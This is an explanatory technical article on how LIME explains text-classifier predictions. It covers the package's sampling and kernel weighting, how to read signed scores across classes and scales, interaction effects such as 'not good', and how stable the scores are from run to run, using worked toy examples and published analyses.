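# LIME for text classifiers: limitations, signed and absolute scores, and polarity summaries

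## How does LIME explain one prediction of a text classifier?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For text, it takes one document and one classifier and returns a list of words, each with a number. A positive number means that the classifier tends to give a chosen class a higher probability when the word is present, and a negative number means that it tends to give a lower one. To get these numbers, LIME makes thousands of copies of the document with words deleted at random, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Because LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, the same procedure works on an old spam filter and on a large neural network.

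### Classifiers, probabilities and tokens

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative reviews, or four news subjects. A neural classifier first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 3 for "positive" and 2 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

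Many current text classifiers are transformers, neural networks in which the internal representation of each word depends on the words around it. Before text enters a transformer, a program called a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. "Delectable", for example, may become several tokens. Standard LIME works on whole words, so it gives each word one score that covers all its pieces.

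### The 2016 objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a whole model. They argued that accuracy on held-out data is not enough to decide this. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject.

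They wanted an explanation short enough for a person to read, and they wanted it to match what the classifier does in the neighbourhood of the document at hand. (It need not match anywhere else, which is what "local" means in the name.) The bet is that a model far too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave more or less linearly around one input. As an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

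Here $x$ is the document and $f$ is the classifier's probability for one class, the target class. With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately. $G$ is a family of simple models, in practice linear ones, and the winning $g$ is the surrogate, the model that stands in for the classifier near $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate fits:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

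Each $z$ is a perturbed text, a copy of the document with some words missing, and $z'$ is the matching row of ones and zeros that records which words remain. The surrogate takes only $z'$ as input, while the classifier takes the text itself. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy differs more from the original, so errors on nearby copies count more. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, limits complexity because it is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

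Solving this exactly is intractable because it would mean searching over all sets of $K$ words. Ribeiro and colleagues approximated the solution by choosing $K$ words with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitting ordinary least squares to those words alone.

They also named two ways LIME can fail, no matter how well the optimisation goes. First, the surrogate's features may be too poor to express what the classifier responds to. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the document, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Both concerns also apply to text. A row of ones and zeros cannot represent word order, for example, or the way "not" changes the word after it.

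### From a review to a table of scores

People usually run LIME with the `lime` Python package, which Ribeiro wrote. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the package's text procedure mathematically, based on the code as of October 2020. The code is now fairly stable. As of mid-2026, its entry in the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, *Lime*, showed that it had last changed almost two years earlier.

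As an example, a made-up classifier scores the review "The plot is dull but the cast is superb" for two classes, negative (class 0) and positive (class 1). Both logits start at zero. The word "superb" adds 3 to the positive logit, "dull" adds 2 to the negative one, and the other words have no effect. The target class is positive, and the full review gets a target probability of 0.73.

The package splits the text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, and lists the distinct words. The review has nine words but only eight distinct ones, because "is" occurs twice. "The" and "the" count separately because the comparison is case-sensitive. Punctuation stays in the text but never gets a score. Splitting at the apostrophe awkwardly turns "isn't" into "isn" and "t", each with its own score.

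To make each perturbed text, the package chooses how many distinct words to remove, drawing the number uniformly from 1 to $d$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the original. It then picks that many words at random and removes every copy of each. By default it makes 4,999 such texts and adds the original, for 5,000 in all. When the number drawn is $d$, it removes every word, so about one perturbed text in every $d$ is empty.

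LIME runs the classifier on all 5,000 texts and records the probabilities. It passes each text as a plain string, so a transformer applies its own tokenizer as usual.

**Weighting.** Each text gets a weight that depends on its cosine distance from the original, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. The original's row is all ones. If a copy has lost a share $t$ of the distinct words, the cosine works out at $\sqrt{1-t}$ and the distance at $1-\sqrt{1-t}$. The package multiplies this distance by 100 and compares it with the kernel width, the setting that decides how fast weight falls off, which is 25 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau drop the factor of 100 from both and write the weight as

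$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2}\right)$$

Only the number of deleted words enters this formula. Losing "superb" and losing "the" put a copy at the same distance from the original, though one of them changes the review completely and the other hardly at all. For the example, a few of the 5,000 rows might look like this:

| Deleted words | Perturbed text | Target probability | Weight |
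|---|---|---|---|
| none | The plot is dull but the cast is superb | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| superb | The plot is dull but the cast is | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| is, dull, cast | The plot but the superb | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The, plot, dull, superb | is but the cast is | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all except "dull" and "the" | dull the | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| all eight | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

**Selecting words.** The LIME package's documentation gives the default length of an explanation as ten words. For explanations of six words or fewer, the package adds words one at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, including the default, it fits a linear model to all the words at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign. The example has only eight words, so the default keeps them all.

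The package then fits a new linear model to the selected words by ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty strength is 1, which has very little effect when the model is fitted to thousands of texts. The coefficients of this second fit are the LIME scores.

A short function, *explain_instance_with_data()*, does the fitting, and TensorWatch includes a readable copy of it. The function sorts the scores by absolute value, largest first, and returns them with their signs. It also returns the surrogate's intercept, its prediction for the original text, and an R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A low R² means the linear surrogate fits the classifier badly even on the texts that produced the scores.

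Because the toy classifier is so simple, its scores need no simulation. Solving the weighted least-squares problem for a very large sample, with the tiny ridge penalty left out, gives:

| Word | LIME score (target class: positive) |
|---|---|
| superb | +0.56 |
| dull | −0.28 |
| The, plot, is, but, the, cast | −0.002 each |

In a real run with 5,000 texts, the scores vary slightly around these values. Adding all the scores to the intercept of 0.44 gives the surrogate's estimate for the full review, which is 0.71. The classifier's actual output is 0.73.

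The six other words have no effect on this classifier's output, but their scores are not quite zero. The softmax makes the effect of "superb" depend on whether "dull" is present. A linear model cannot represent that dependence, so a little of the fitting error goes into the six words' scores.

Deleting "superb" from the full review lowers the probability by 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61, which is the word's single-deletion effect. If "dull" has already been deleted, removing "superb" lowers the probability by only 0.45. The LIME score of 0.56 is between these two values because the perturbed texts include both situations.

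### How local the neighbourhood is

The name promises a local explanation, and the weights are supposed to deliver it. At the default kernel width they fall off slowly:

| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

A copy that has lost half its vocabulary still has half the weight of the intact review. The number of deletions is uniform from 1 to $d$, so before weighting, the average perturbed text has lost slightly more than half of its distinct words. For a long text, integrating the formula over all values of $t$ gives a weighted average of about 30% of the words missing. Texts that have lost more than half their words carry about 18% of the total weight, nearly as much as the texts that have lost less than a tenth (about 20%).

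Few of the perturbed texts are close to the original. In a review with 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 4,999 perturbed texts, or one in a hundred, have lost exactly one word, so the package removes each word on its own an average of 0.5 times. What it learns about a word comes almost entirely from texts that are missing many other words too. This would be harmless for a classifier that just adds up word weights. But a transformer's treatment of a word depends on the words around it, so the word's score describes the model's behaviour across a wide range of incomplete texts, only a small part of which is close to the original.

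A smaller kernel width would narrow the neighbourhood but leave fewer texts with much weight. Mardaoui and Garreau call the kernel width the method's main free parameter, know of no principled way to choose it, and find the default unsatisfactory.

Some sampled texts lose few words and others lose nearly all, so any two words tend to be kept or removed together. For a long text, the correlation between the presence of two words is one third before weighting and about 0.2 after it. When the package drops a word from the explanation, the remaining words therefore pick up part of that word's effect in the second fit. As a result, asking for 20 words instead of ten also changes the scores of the first ten.

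### Where the code and the paper part ways

People often cite the 2016 paper for scores that came out of the package, and the two do not describe quite the same algorithm.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues | `lime` package, text defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Lasso | largest coefficients, or stepwise addition for six words or fewer |
| Final fit | least squares | ridge regression, penalty 1 |
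| Intercept | none in the formula | yes |
| Kernel, for distance $D$ | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, with $\nu$ = 25 and $D$ multiplied by 100 |
| Texts per explanation | 15,000 in the simulated-user experiments | 5,000 |

The Lasso is still an option in the package. The two kernels have the same shape, but converting a width from one formula to the other requires a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. These differences probably don't matter much for a short review with a couple of strong words, but they matter more for anyone trying to reproduce a published score.

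By default, the LIME package explains the class with index 1, whatever the classifier predicted, which can mislead users because the package gives no warning. In a sentiment model, class 1 is often "positive", so the explanation of a scathing review gives negative weights to its harshest words. In a news classifier with four subjects, class 1 may be a subject unrelated to the article. Requesting the top label instead makes the package explain the predicted class.

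The package also removes all copies of a word together by default. The LIME documentation recommends turning this off only if the classifier uses word order in some way, as a transformer does. With the setting off, each occurrence gets its own score, but the package replaces removed words with a placeholder string instead of deleting them, which distorts the text in a different way. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper in a Python library for explaining models, scores each position separately by default and splits the text with the classifier's own tokenizer, so a score there may belong to a fragment of a word.

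Other libraries have their own implementations of LIME. Captum, a library of explanation methods, fits the surrogate to logits in the image example of its tutorial *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*. When the television in a photograph is blacked out, the regression uses the logit for the class "television", 3.21, rather than the probability, 0.0065. Scores in that example reach 2.85, which is too large to be a change in probability. ELI5, another Python library, lists several differences from the original, including an option to generate the neighbourhood by estimating the density of the data. A LIME score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which package produced it and with what settings. From here on, "LIME score" means the coefficient from the standard package, on the probability scale, unless stated otherwise.

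### What an explanation costs

By default, each explanation takes 5,000 runs of the classifier. Explaining more classes doesn't require more runs, because each run yields the probabilities for all classes, and the package can fit a separate surrogate for each class to the same outputs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples, but explaining one prediction of Inception, a deep image network, took them around ten minutes.

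A transformer is closer to the second case, though a graphics processor speeds it up considerably. At 200 texts a second, one explanation takes 25 seconds. Explaining 1,000 reviews takes five million runs, or about seven hours. The standard package passes all 5,000 strings to the user's function in a single list, so that function has to split them into batches that fit in memory. Captum has a setting for the batch size.

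Using fewer perturbed texts reduces LIME's computation. A DIANNA tutorial on legal documents uses 2,000, but warns that too few samples give a noisy explanation and suggests repeating the run to check whether the results are stable.

Very short texts need fewer runs. Eight distinct words have only 256 subsets, so most of the 5,000 runs in the example repeat a text that the classifier has already processed. Captum's image example, which has four segments and therefore 16 combinations, runs each combination once. The same method works for texts of up to 12 distinct words, which have at most 4,096 subsets. If each subset also gets a weight for its chance of being drawn, the scores are the same as those from an unlimited sample, with no randomness.

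## What does the sign of a LIME score mean?

The sign of a LIME score shows whether a word raises or lowers the predicted probability of a class, on average, across shortened copies of the document. Most misreadings come from assuming that the word has the same effect in the full document, where it can have the opposite effect.

### What the scores converge to

As the number of perturbed texts grows, the scores settle on fixed values, and Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what those values are. Their analysis follows the package's defaults, except that it skips the selection step and gives every word a score. As before, $f$ is the target probability and $\pi$ a copy's weight; $z_j$ is 1 if the copy retains word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random copies. The limit score of word $j$ is

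$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Bigl\{\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\Bigr\}$$

The constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend on the number of distinct words $d$ and on the kernel width, but not on the classifier. For a long text and a very wide kernel, which gives all copies the same weight, $\sigma_2/c_d$ is close to 6 and the other two ratios are close to $-6/d$. The differences between words' scores therefore come mostly from the middle term. The other terms add a correction that is nearly the same for every word.

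The classifier's output enters this formula only through averages, so the scores are linear in the classifier. If one model's output is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two models. Mardaoui and Garreau checked this on a pair of random forests and found that it held, apart from sampling noise. They also showed that a model with constant output gives every word a score of exactly 0, with the constant going into the intercept. These two facts determine how the signs for different classes relate to each other, as shown below.

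With the wide kernel and a long text, the formula reduces to something readable:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}]\Bigr)$$

This is the mean output when the word is present minus the typical mean when other words are present, all multiplied by 3. The paper's main text omits the factor of 3, but the supplement includes it. The comparison is with other words because copies that retain "superb" are longer than copies that lack it. Copies with "superb" retain two thirds of the other words on average, while copies without it retain only one third, so comparing these two groups directly would credit "superb" with the effect of length.

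The approximation is fine for strong words but unreliable for weak ones. For a classifier that outputs 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise, the exact limit scores are 1 for "food" and 0 for every other word. The approximation instead gives each of the other words a score of about $-1/d$, or −0.01 in a text of 100 distinct words, so its sign is unreliable for scores this small.

Rearranging the exact formula for a long text gives a version that works at any kernel width:

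$$\beta_j \approx \frac{\int_0^1 w(u)\,\Delta_j(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 w(u)\,du}, \qquad w(u) = u(1-u)\,\psi(1-u)$$

Here $u$ is the share of words that a copy retains and $\psi$ is the kernel weight for the share deleted. Among copies of equal length, $\Delta_j(u)$ is the mean output of those that contain word $j$ minus the mean output of those that don't. The LIME score of word $j$ is a weighted average of these differences, so it is positive when copies that contain the word have the higher output on that average.

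The factor $u(1-u)$ shifts weight further from the original text than the kernel alone does, because few nearly complete copies are missing the word. At the default width, $w$ peaks where about a third of the words are missing. Copies missing less than a tenth of their words get about 6% of the weight in this average, and copies missing more than half get about 24%.

### Classifiers simple enough to check

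Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible explanations for models that people can already understand. They first considered small decision trees that depend only on whether certain words are present.

The building block is a classifier that outputs 1 if a text contains all $p$ required words and 0 otherwise. For a long text and a wide kernel, the paper's formula gives each required word a score of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$, which is 1 when $p=1$, 0.5 when $p=2$ and 0.3 when $p=3$. The default kernel width gives more weight to copies with fewer words removed, which raises the scores for $p=2$ and $p=3$ to about 0.63 and 0.43.

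One of their trees outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As arithmetic on presence indicators that is

$$z_{\text{food}} + z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}} - z_{\text{food}}\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}}$$

and linearity allows scoring it term by term. In a long review, "food" gets about 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, and the other two get 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20 each. All three signs are right, and the word at the root of the tree has the largest score. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the results clustered around their exact predictions.

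Words that the tree ignores are less tidy. For tabular data, earlier work had proved that LIME gives an unused feature a score of 0. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text, and in fact it is false. Putting the two-word classifier into their formula with a wide kernel gives every irrelevant word a score of $-1/(d(d-1))$. In a text of eight distinct words that is −0.018, with a minus sign that reflects nothing about the word. (The −0.002 for "plot" and "cast" in the toy review arose the same way.)

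Their other test case was a linear model on TF-IDF values. TF-IDF gives each word in a document a number that is large if the word is frequent there and rare in the wider collection, and the version they used rescales the document's numbers so that their squares sum to 1. If the model multiplies the value of word $j$ by a coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds everything up, then

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \cdot \lambda_j \cdot \text{TF-IDF}_j$$

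TF-IDF values are never negative, so the score has the same sign as the model's own coefficient. The constant exceeds 1 because of the rescaling, which inflates the values of the remaining words when others are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the result for an infinitely wide kernel, and it still fitted LIME's output well at the default width. At a fifth of the default width, it overestimated the absolute values of the scores.

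The general formula also applies to transformers, because it requires only a bounded output that depends on which words remain. But the reassuring results about signs don't extend to them, because those results depend on knowing what the classifier computes, and a transformer is neither a check for a short list of required words nor a weighted sum.

The closest result is in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), which extends the analysis to a much smaller related model, a classifier with a single attention layer. Attention is how a transformer mixes information between words. Each word gets a positive weight and contributes a vector, called its value, in proportion to that weight. The paper's variant of LIME replaces a deleted word with an unknown-word token and explains the model's raw score rather than a probability.

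In long texts, a word's LIME score is then roughly proportional to what the word adds to the output at its position minus what the unknown-word token would add there. The sign comes from the value vector and the final layer, since attention weights are always positive. In one of the paper's sentiment examples, seven explanation methods all marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient-based method gave it a negative score.

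Lopardo and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to deeper networks, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. So no theorem guarantees that the sign of a LIME score matches anything simple inside a BERT-sized model.

### Signs across classes

Some facts about the sign hold for any classifier, transformers included, as long as its class probabilities sum to 1.

With two classes, the probability of one is 1 minus the probability of the other. By linearity, a word's score for the first class is its score under the constant 1, which is zero, minus its score for the second:

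$$\beta_j^{\,1-f} = \beta_j^{\,1} - \beta_j^{\,f} = -\beta_j^{\,f}$$

The two scores are exact opposites in every finite run as well as in the limit, because weighted least squares and ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept are also linear in the outputs. This requires the same perturbed texts and the same selected words for both classes. A single run of the package meets both conditions, since mirrored outputs lead to the same selection. Two separate runs draw different perturbed texts, so their scores are only roughly opposite. Explaining both classes of a two-class model therefore swaps the colours but adds no information.

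With more than two classes, the probabilities still sum to 1, so each word's scores over all the classes sum to zero. A word with a positive score for one class must therefore have negative scores elsewhere, even for classes it has nothing to do with.

Suppose a news classifier has four subjects and only one word in an article affects its output. Without "goalkeeper", the probabilities are 0.60 for business, 0.30 for politics, 0.08 for technology and 0.02 for sport. The word adds 4 to the sport logit and leaves the other logits alone:

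| Class | Without "goalkeeper" | With it | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| business | 0.60 | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| politics | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| technology | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| sport | 0.02 | 0.53 | +0.51 |

Business has the most negative score because it had the most probability to lose. The classifier has not learned that goalkeepers are evidence against business in particular.

Published explanations rarely show a word's scores summing to zero across classes. For a model with many classes, the package selects words separately for each class, so a word may appear in one class's list of ten but not in another's. The scores no longer sum to zero if missing entries are treated as zeros, or if each class is refitted on a different set of words.

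### Raising the logit, lowering the probability

The LIME package explains probabilities while some other implementations explain logits, and the choice can reverse a sign.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, proved when this happens. Let a word add $\xi_k$ to the logit of each class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the class probabilities without the word. A word with $\xi_y > 0$ nevertheless lowers the probability of class $y$ if

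$$e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}\, e^{\xi_k}$$

The right-hand side is the average boost to the other classes, weighted toward those that were already likely. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor because it boosts its own class, but by less than this average.

For example, let the logits for business, technology and sport be 1, 1 and 0 without the word "startup", and 2, 3 and 0 with it. The word raises the business logit by 1 but the technology logit by 2, so the probability of business falls from 0.42 to 0.26. In the inequality, the left side is $e^1 = 2.72$ and the right side is 5.67. If no other word matters, LIME gives "startup" a score of −0.16 for business on the probability scale and +1 on the logit scale.

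Both signs are correct, but they mean different things, and the logit's sign is easier to misread. The zero-sum rule does not apply to logits. A word that adds 1 to every logit would get +1 for every class in a logit explanation, but it would not change any prediction, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits.

Cai and colleagues tested gradient-based explanations on images and did not test LIME. Their theorem is part of an argument about tests that retrain the model, but its proof concerns only softmax, so it also applies to text classifiers. In a model with several related classes, a negative score on an apparently relevant word is not by itself evidence of a bad explanation.

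### "Not good"

Interactions between words cause a different kind of trouble, because there the sign depends on which copies LIME averages over. Take the two-word review "not good", with positive as the target class, and suppose that a classifier gives these outputs:

| Text | Target probability |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

This is sensible behaviour for a sentiment model. The word "good" raises the probability by 0.4 on its own but lowers it by 0.3 after "not", because "not good" is a clearer complaint than "not" alone.

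Fitting a linear model to the four texts with equal weights gives "good" a score of (0.4 − 0.3)/2 = +0.05, the average of its two effects, and gives "not" a score of −0.45. But in the review itself, the single-deletion effect of "good" is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The score is positive because the fit also uses the review with "not" deleted, where "good" has an effect of +0.4.

The surrogate estimates 0.275 for the full review, while the classifier outputs 0.1. The surrogate is also off by 0.175 on each of the other three texts, and its R² is 0.63. No linear model can fit these four points better with equal weights, because a linear model has no term for the two words occurring together.

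Now put the two words into a long review whose other words have no effect. A copy that retains a share $u$ of the words still contains "not" with probability $u$, so the average effect of "good" in such copies is $0.4 - 0.7u$. The sign of the score then depends on how complete the copies are, which is what the kernel width controls:

| Kernel width | Average share of words missing | Score of "good" | Score of "not" |
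|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | −0.16 | −0.66 |
| 25 (default) | 37% | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| very wide | 50% | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| single deletion, for comparison | only the word itself | −0.30 | −0.80 |

The averages in the second column use the weights $w(u)$ from above. The classifier and the review are the same in every row. The score for "not" is clearly negative in every row, while the score for "good" changes sign somewhere above the default width. At the default, the score for "good" is so close to zero that a reader would probably overlook it. A near-zero score can mean that the classifier ignores a word, or that the word has strong effects in both directions that cancel.

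Mardaoui and Garreau found a flip of this kind with the package itself. When they varied the kernel width, the score of the word "came" in one explanation was negative around 10 and positive above 20, in the package's units. The default of 25 is only slightly inside the positive range. ELI5's documentation also warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can give the opposite explanation.

If the classifier added up a fixed effect for each word, each word's limit score would be the same at every kernel width. So when changing the width flips a score's sign, and the change is larger than the sampling noise, the classifier's response to at least some of the words depends on what else is in the text. Many scores don't flip. For the tree built on "food", Mardaoui and Garreau tried widths of 5 and 35 in the package's units, and the order of the scores stayed the same.

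### A score is not the probability lost on deletion

Users commonly read a word's score as the amount by which the predicted probability would fall if the word were removed. The README of the LIME package recommends this interpretation. In its newsgroup example, the predicted probability of atheism is 0.57, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism. According to the README, the classifier should therefore give 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without the two words.

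Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) write even more directly in *A Survey of Explainable AI* that, with a score of 0.15 for "Posting", removing the word takes atheism from 0.58 to 0.43 and raises Christianity by 0.15. The claim about atheism treats the surrogate as if it were the classifier. The claim about Christianity holds for the surrogate, because the two classes mirror each other. They also describe LIME as removing words one by one, which would justify their reading if it were true.

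For that kind of classifier the shortcut can work well. In one run on the same two newsgroups, "Posting" and "Host" had scores that added up to 0.29 in absolute value, and setting both words to zero in the random forest's input moved its output by 0.27. The shortcut is exact if every word has the same effect whatever surrounds it. Away from that case it can fail badly, as these examples show for the default kernel width:

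| Classifier and text | Word | LIME score | Single-deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| toy review, "dull" and "superb" | superb | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| long text, output 1 only if two required words are both present | either one | +0.63 | +1 |
| long review, "food" or both "about" and "everything" | food | +0.57 | 0 |
| long review containing "not good" | good | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The "food" row is the clearest example. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them has no effect, because the other two still satisfy the tree's conditions. LIME nevertheless gives all three positive scores. These scores are arguably more useful than the zero deletion effects, since the classifier does respond to these words, and single deletions miss this only because the words are redundant. But a user who expects deleting "food" to lower the probability by 0.57 will be wrong.

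The surrogate's R² is only a partial safeguard. Few of the copies it covers are close to the original, so it can be fairly high even when the estimate for the full text is poor. A direct way to find out how removing a word affects the classifier's output is to delete the word and run the classifier again. This takes one extra run per word, compared with the 5,000 that LIME has already used.

### Sentiment, correctness and cause

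The sign of a word's score is relative to the target class, but when words are colour-coded, readers can mistake it for something else, most easily sentiment. In the toy review, "dull" has a negative score only because the target class is positive. In a classifier of news subjects, the sign has no connection to tone, so "disaster" may have a positive score for world news and "delightful" a negative one. Even in a sentiment model with positive as the target class, a word of praise can have a negative score, as "good" does in the long review above.

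A plus sign also doesn't mean that the word is good evidence for the right answer, because LIME never uses the true label. If the classifier mistakes a sarcastic complaint for praise, the words with the largest positive scores are likely to be the ones that caused the error. A prediction can also be correct for poor reasons, as with the newsgroup post. Gomes and colleagues report that "Posting", a word from the email header, occurs in 21.6% of the training texts but in only two from the Christian newsgroup. The classifier learned that pattern, which gave the right answer for this post. The plus sign towards atheism therefore describes the model accurately, even though the pattern would be a terrible guide to posts from anywhere else.

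The sign of a LIME score is causal in one sense. LIME deletes words at random from copies of the document and records the classifier's output for each copy, which is an experiment on the classifier. A clearly positive score is evidence that the word's presence raises the output, averaged over those copies. The experiment does not test why the document belongs to its class.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between causal and spurious cues. A causal cue, such as the body of a car in a photograph, stays reliable when the surroundings change. A spurious cue, such as a highway in the background, only tends to appear with cars in the training data. Ordinary training does not stop a model from relying on spurious cues. "Posting" is a spurious cue that gets a plus sign because the forest uses it, as would a word that really does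 express disbelief. Telling the two kinds apart takes knowledge of the subject, or test documents in which the header and the topic no longer go together.

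## How much do LIME scores change from run to run?

At the default settings, running LIME again on the same text and the same classifier usually moves a score by about 0.01 or less. That hardly matters for a word with a score of 0.5. But it is enough to reorder words with similar scores, or to flip the sign of a word whose score is close to zero. Larger changes usually have another cause:

| What changes | What stays the same | Do more perturbed texts help? |
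|---|---|---|
| the random deletions | text, classifier, settings | yes |
| a setting, such as the kernel width | text, classifier | no |
| the wording of the text | its meaning, the classifier, settings | no |
| the classifier, through retraining | text, settings, training data | no |

More perturbed texts bring the scores closer to their limit values. A new setting, wording or classifier moves the limit values themselves.

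### Why two runs differ

LIME scores change from run to run because the surrogate doesn't fit the classifier perfectly. Each run draws different perturbed texts, so the surrogate's errors differ, and this slightly changes every score. If the classifier simply added up a fixed effect for each word, the surrogate would fit every perturbed text perfectly, and any large enough sample would give the same scores, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty.

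The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over many runs. For a long text with every word kept in the explanation, the usual large-sample formula for weighted least squares gives

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\int_0^1 u(1-u)\,\psi(1-u)^2\,du}{\left(\int_0^1 u(1-u)\,\psi(1-u)\,du\right)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbed texts, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the surrogate's error, and $u$ and $\psi$ are, as before, the share of words retained and the kernel weight. This assumes that the errors are about as large on short copies as on long ones. At the default kernel width the ratio of integrals is 8.2, so the standard error is about $2.9\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or $0.04\,\sigma$ with 5,000 texts. If the classifier's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the surrogate's R² is 0.75, then $\sigma$ is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.006.

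The long review containing "not good" is a useful test because its score for "good" was so close to zero. Suppose the review has 100 distinct words and only "not" and "good" affect the output. At the default width, the limit score of "good" is −0.044. With 5,000 texts, the same calculation with the actual errors gives a standard error of 0.008, so practically every run gives "good" a negative score. With 500 texts, the standard error more than triples, and about one run in twenty gives it a positive one.

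The other 98 words have limit scores of almost exactly zero and standard errors of about 0.006. If the user asks for the default ten words, LIME returns "not", "good" and eight words selected by noise. Most of those eight will be words whose scores happened to exceed 0.01 in absolute value, and their signs will be nearly random. The next run will replace most of the eight with different words.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on newsgroup posts classified by naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each word as separate evidence. For one post in a test of electronics against cryptography, LIME chose the same three words every time, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about Christianity and atheism, they recorded six words per run, and the words varied between runs.

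### Short texts and long ones

With few distinct words, 5,000 draws can cover all or most of the possible deletions. The coverage collapses as texts grow:

| Distinct words, $d$ | Possible texts, $2^d$ | Different texts in a run of 5,000 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 2,080 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 4,000 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | about 4,900 |

Even for an eight-word input, two runs don't agree exactly. Both include all 256 texts, but in different proportions. A given text with four words missing appears nine times on average, but by chance it may appear five times or fourteen. Running each text once with its exact weight, as described earlier, removes this noise completely.

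LIME doesn't need high coverage of long texts, because it estimates only one coefficient per word and an intercept, and the standard error above doesn't depend on $d$ once the text is long. Longer texts still tend to get less stable explanations, probably because the same total effect is spread over more words. The noise stays the same size while the scores and the gaps between them shrink.

### A guarantee that asks for too much

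Mardaoui and Garreau also proved a bound on how many perturbed texts are enough for the scores to settle near their limit values. To keep the combined error of all the scores below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, for a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

$$n \geq 2^9 \cdot 70^4 \cdot d^9 \cdot e^{10/\nu^2} \cdot \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25 in the paper's units, so the exponential factor is $e^{10/0.25^2} = e^{160}$, or about $3 \times 10^{69}$. For a review with 35 distinct words, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the bound is about $10^{96}$ texts. Without the exponential factor, it would still be $10^{27}$.

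The theorem is correct, but it gives only a sufficient condition, and a very loose one. To limit how much the regression can magnify sampling errors, the proof replaces every kernel weight with the smallest possible one, the 0.0003 that an empty text gets. For 35 words, this gives a magnification of at most $3 \times 10^{21}$, whereas computing it directly at the default kernel width gives about 30. Mardaoui and Garreau suspected that the dependence on $d$ was also too pessimistic, and saw no loss of accuracy between a review with 29 distinct words and one with 52.

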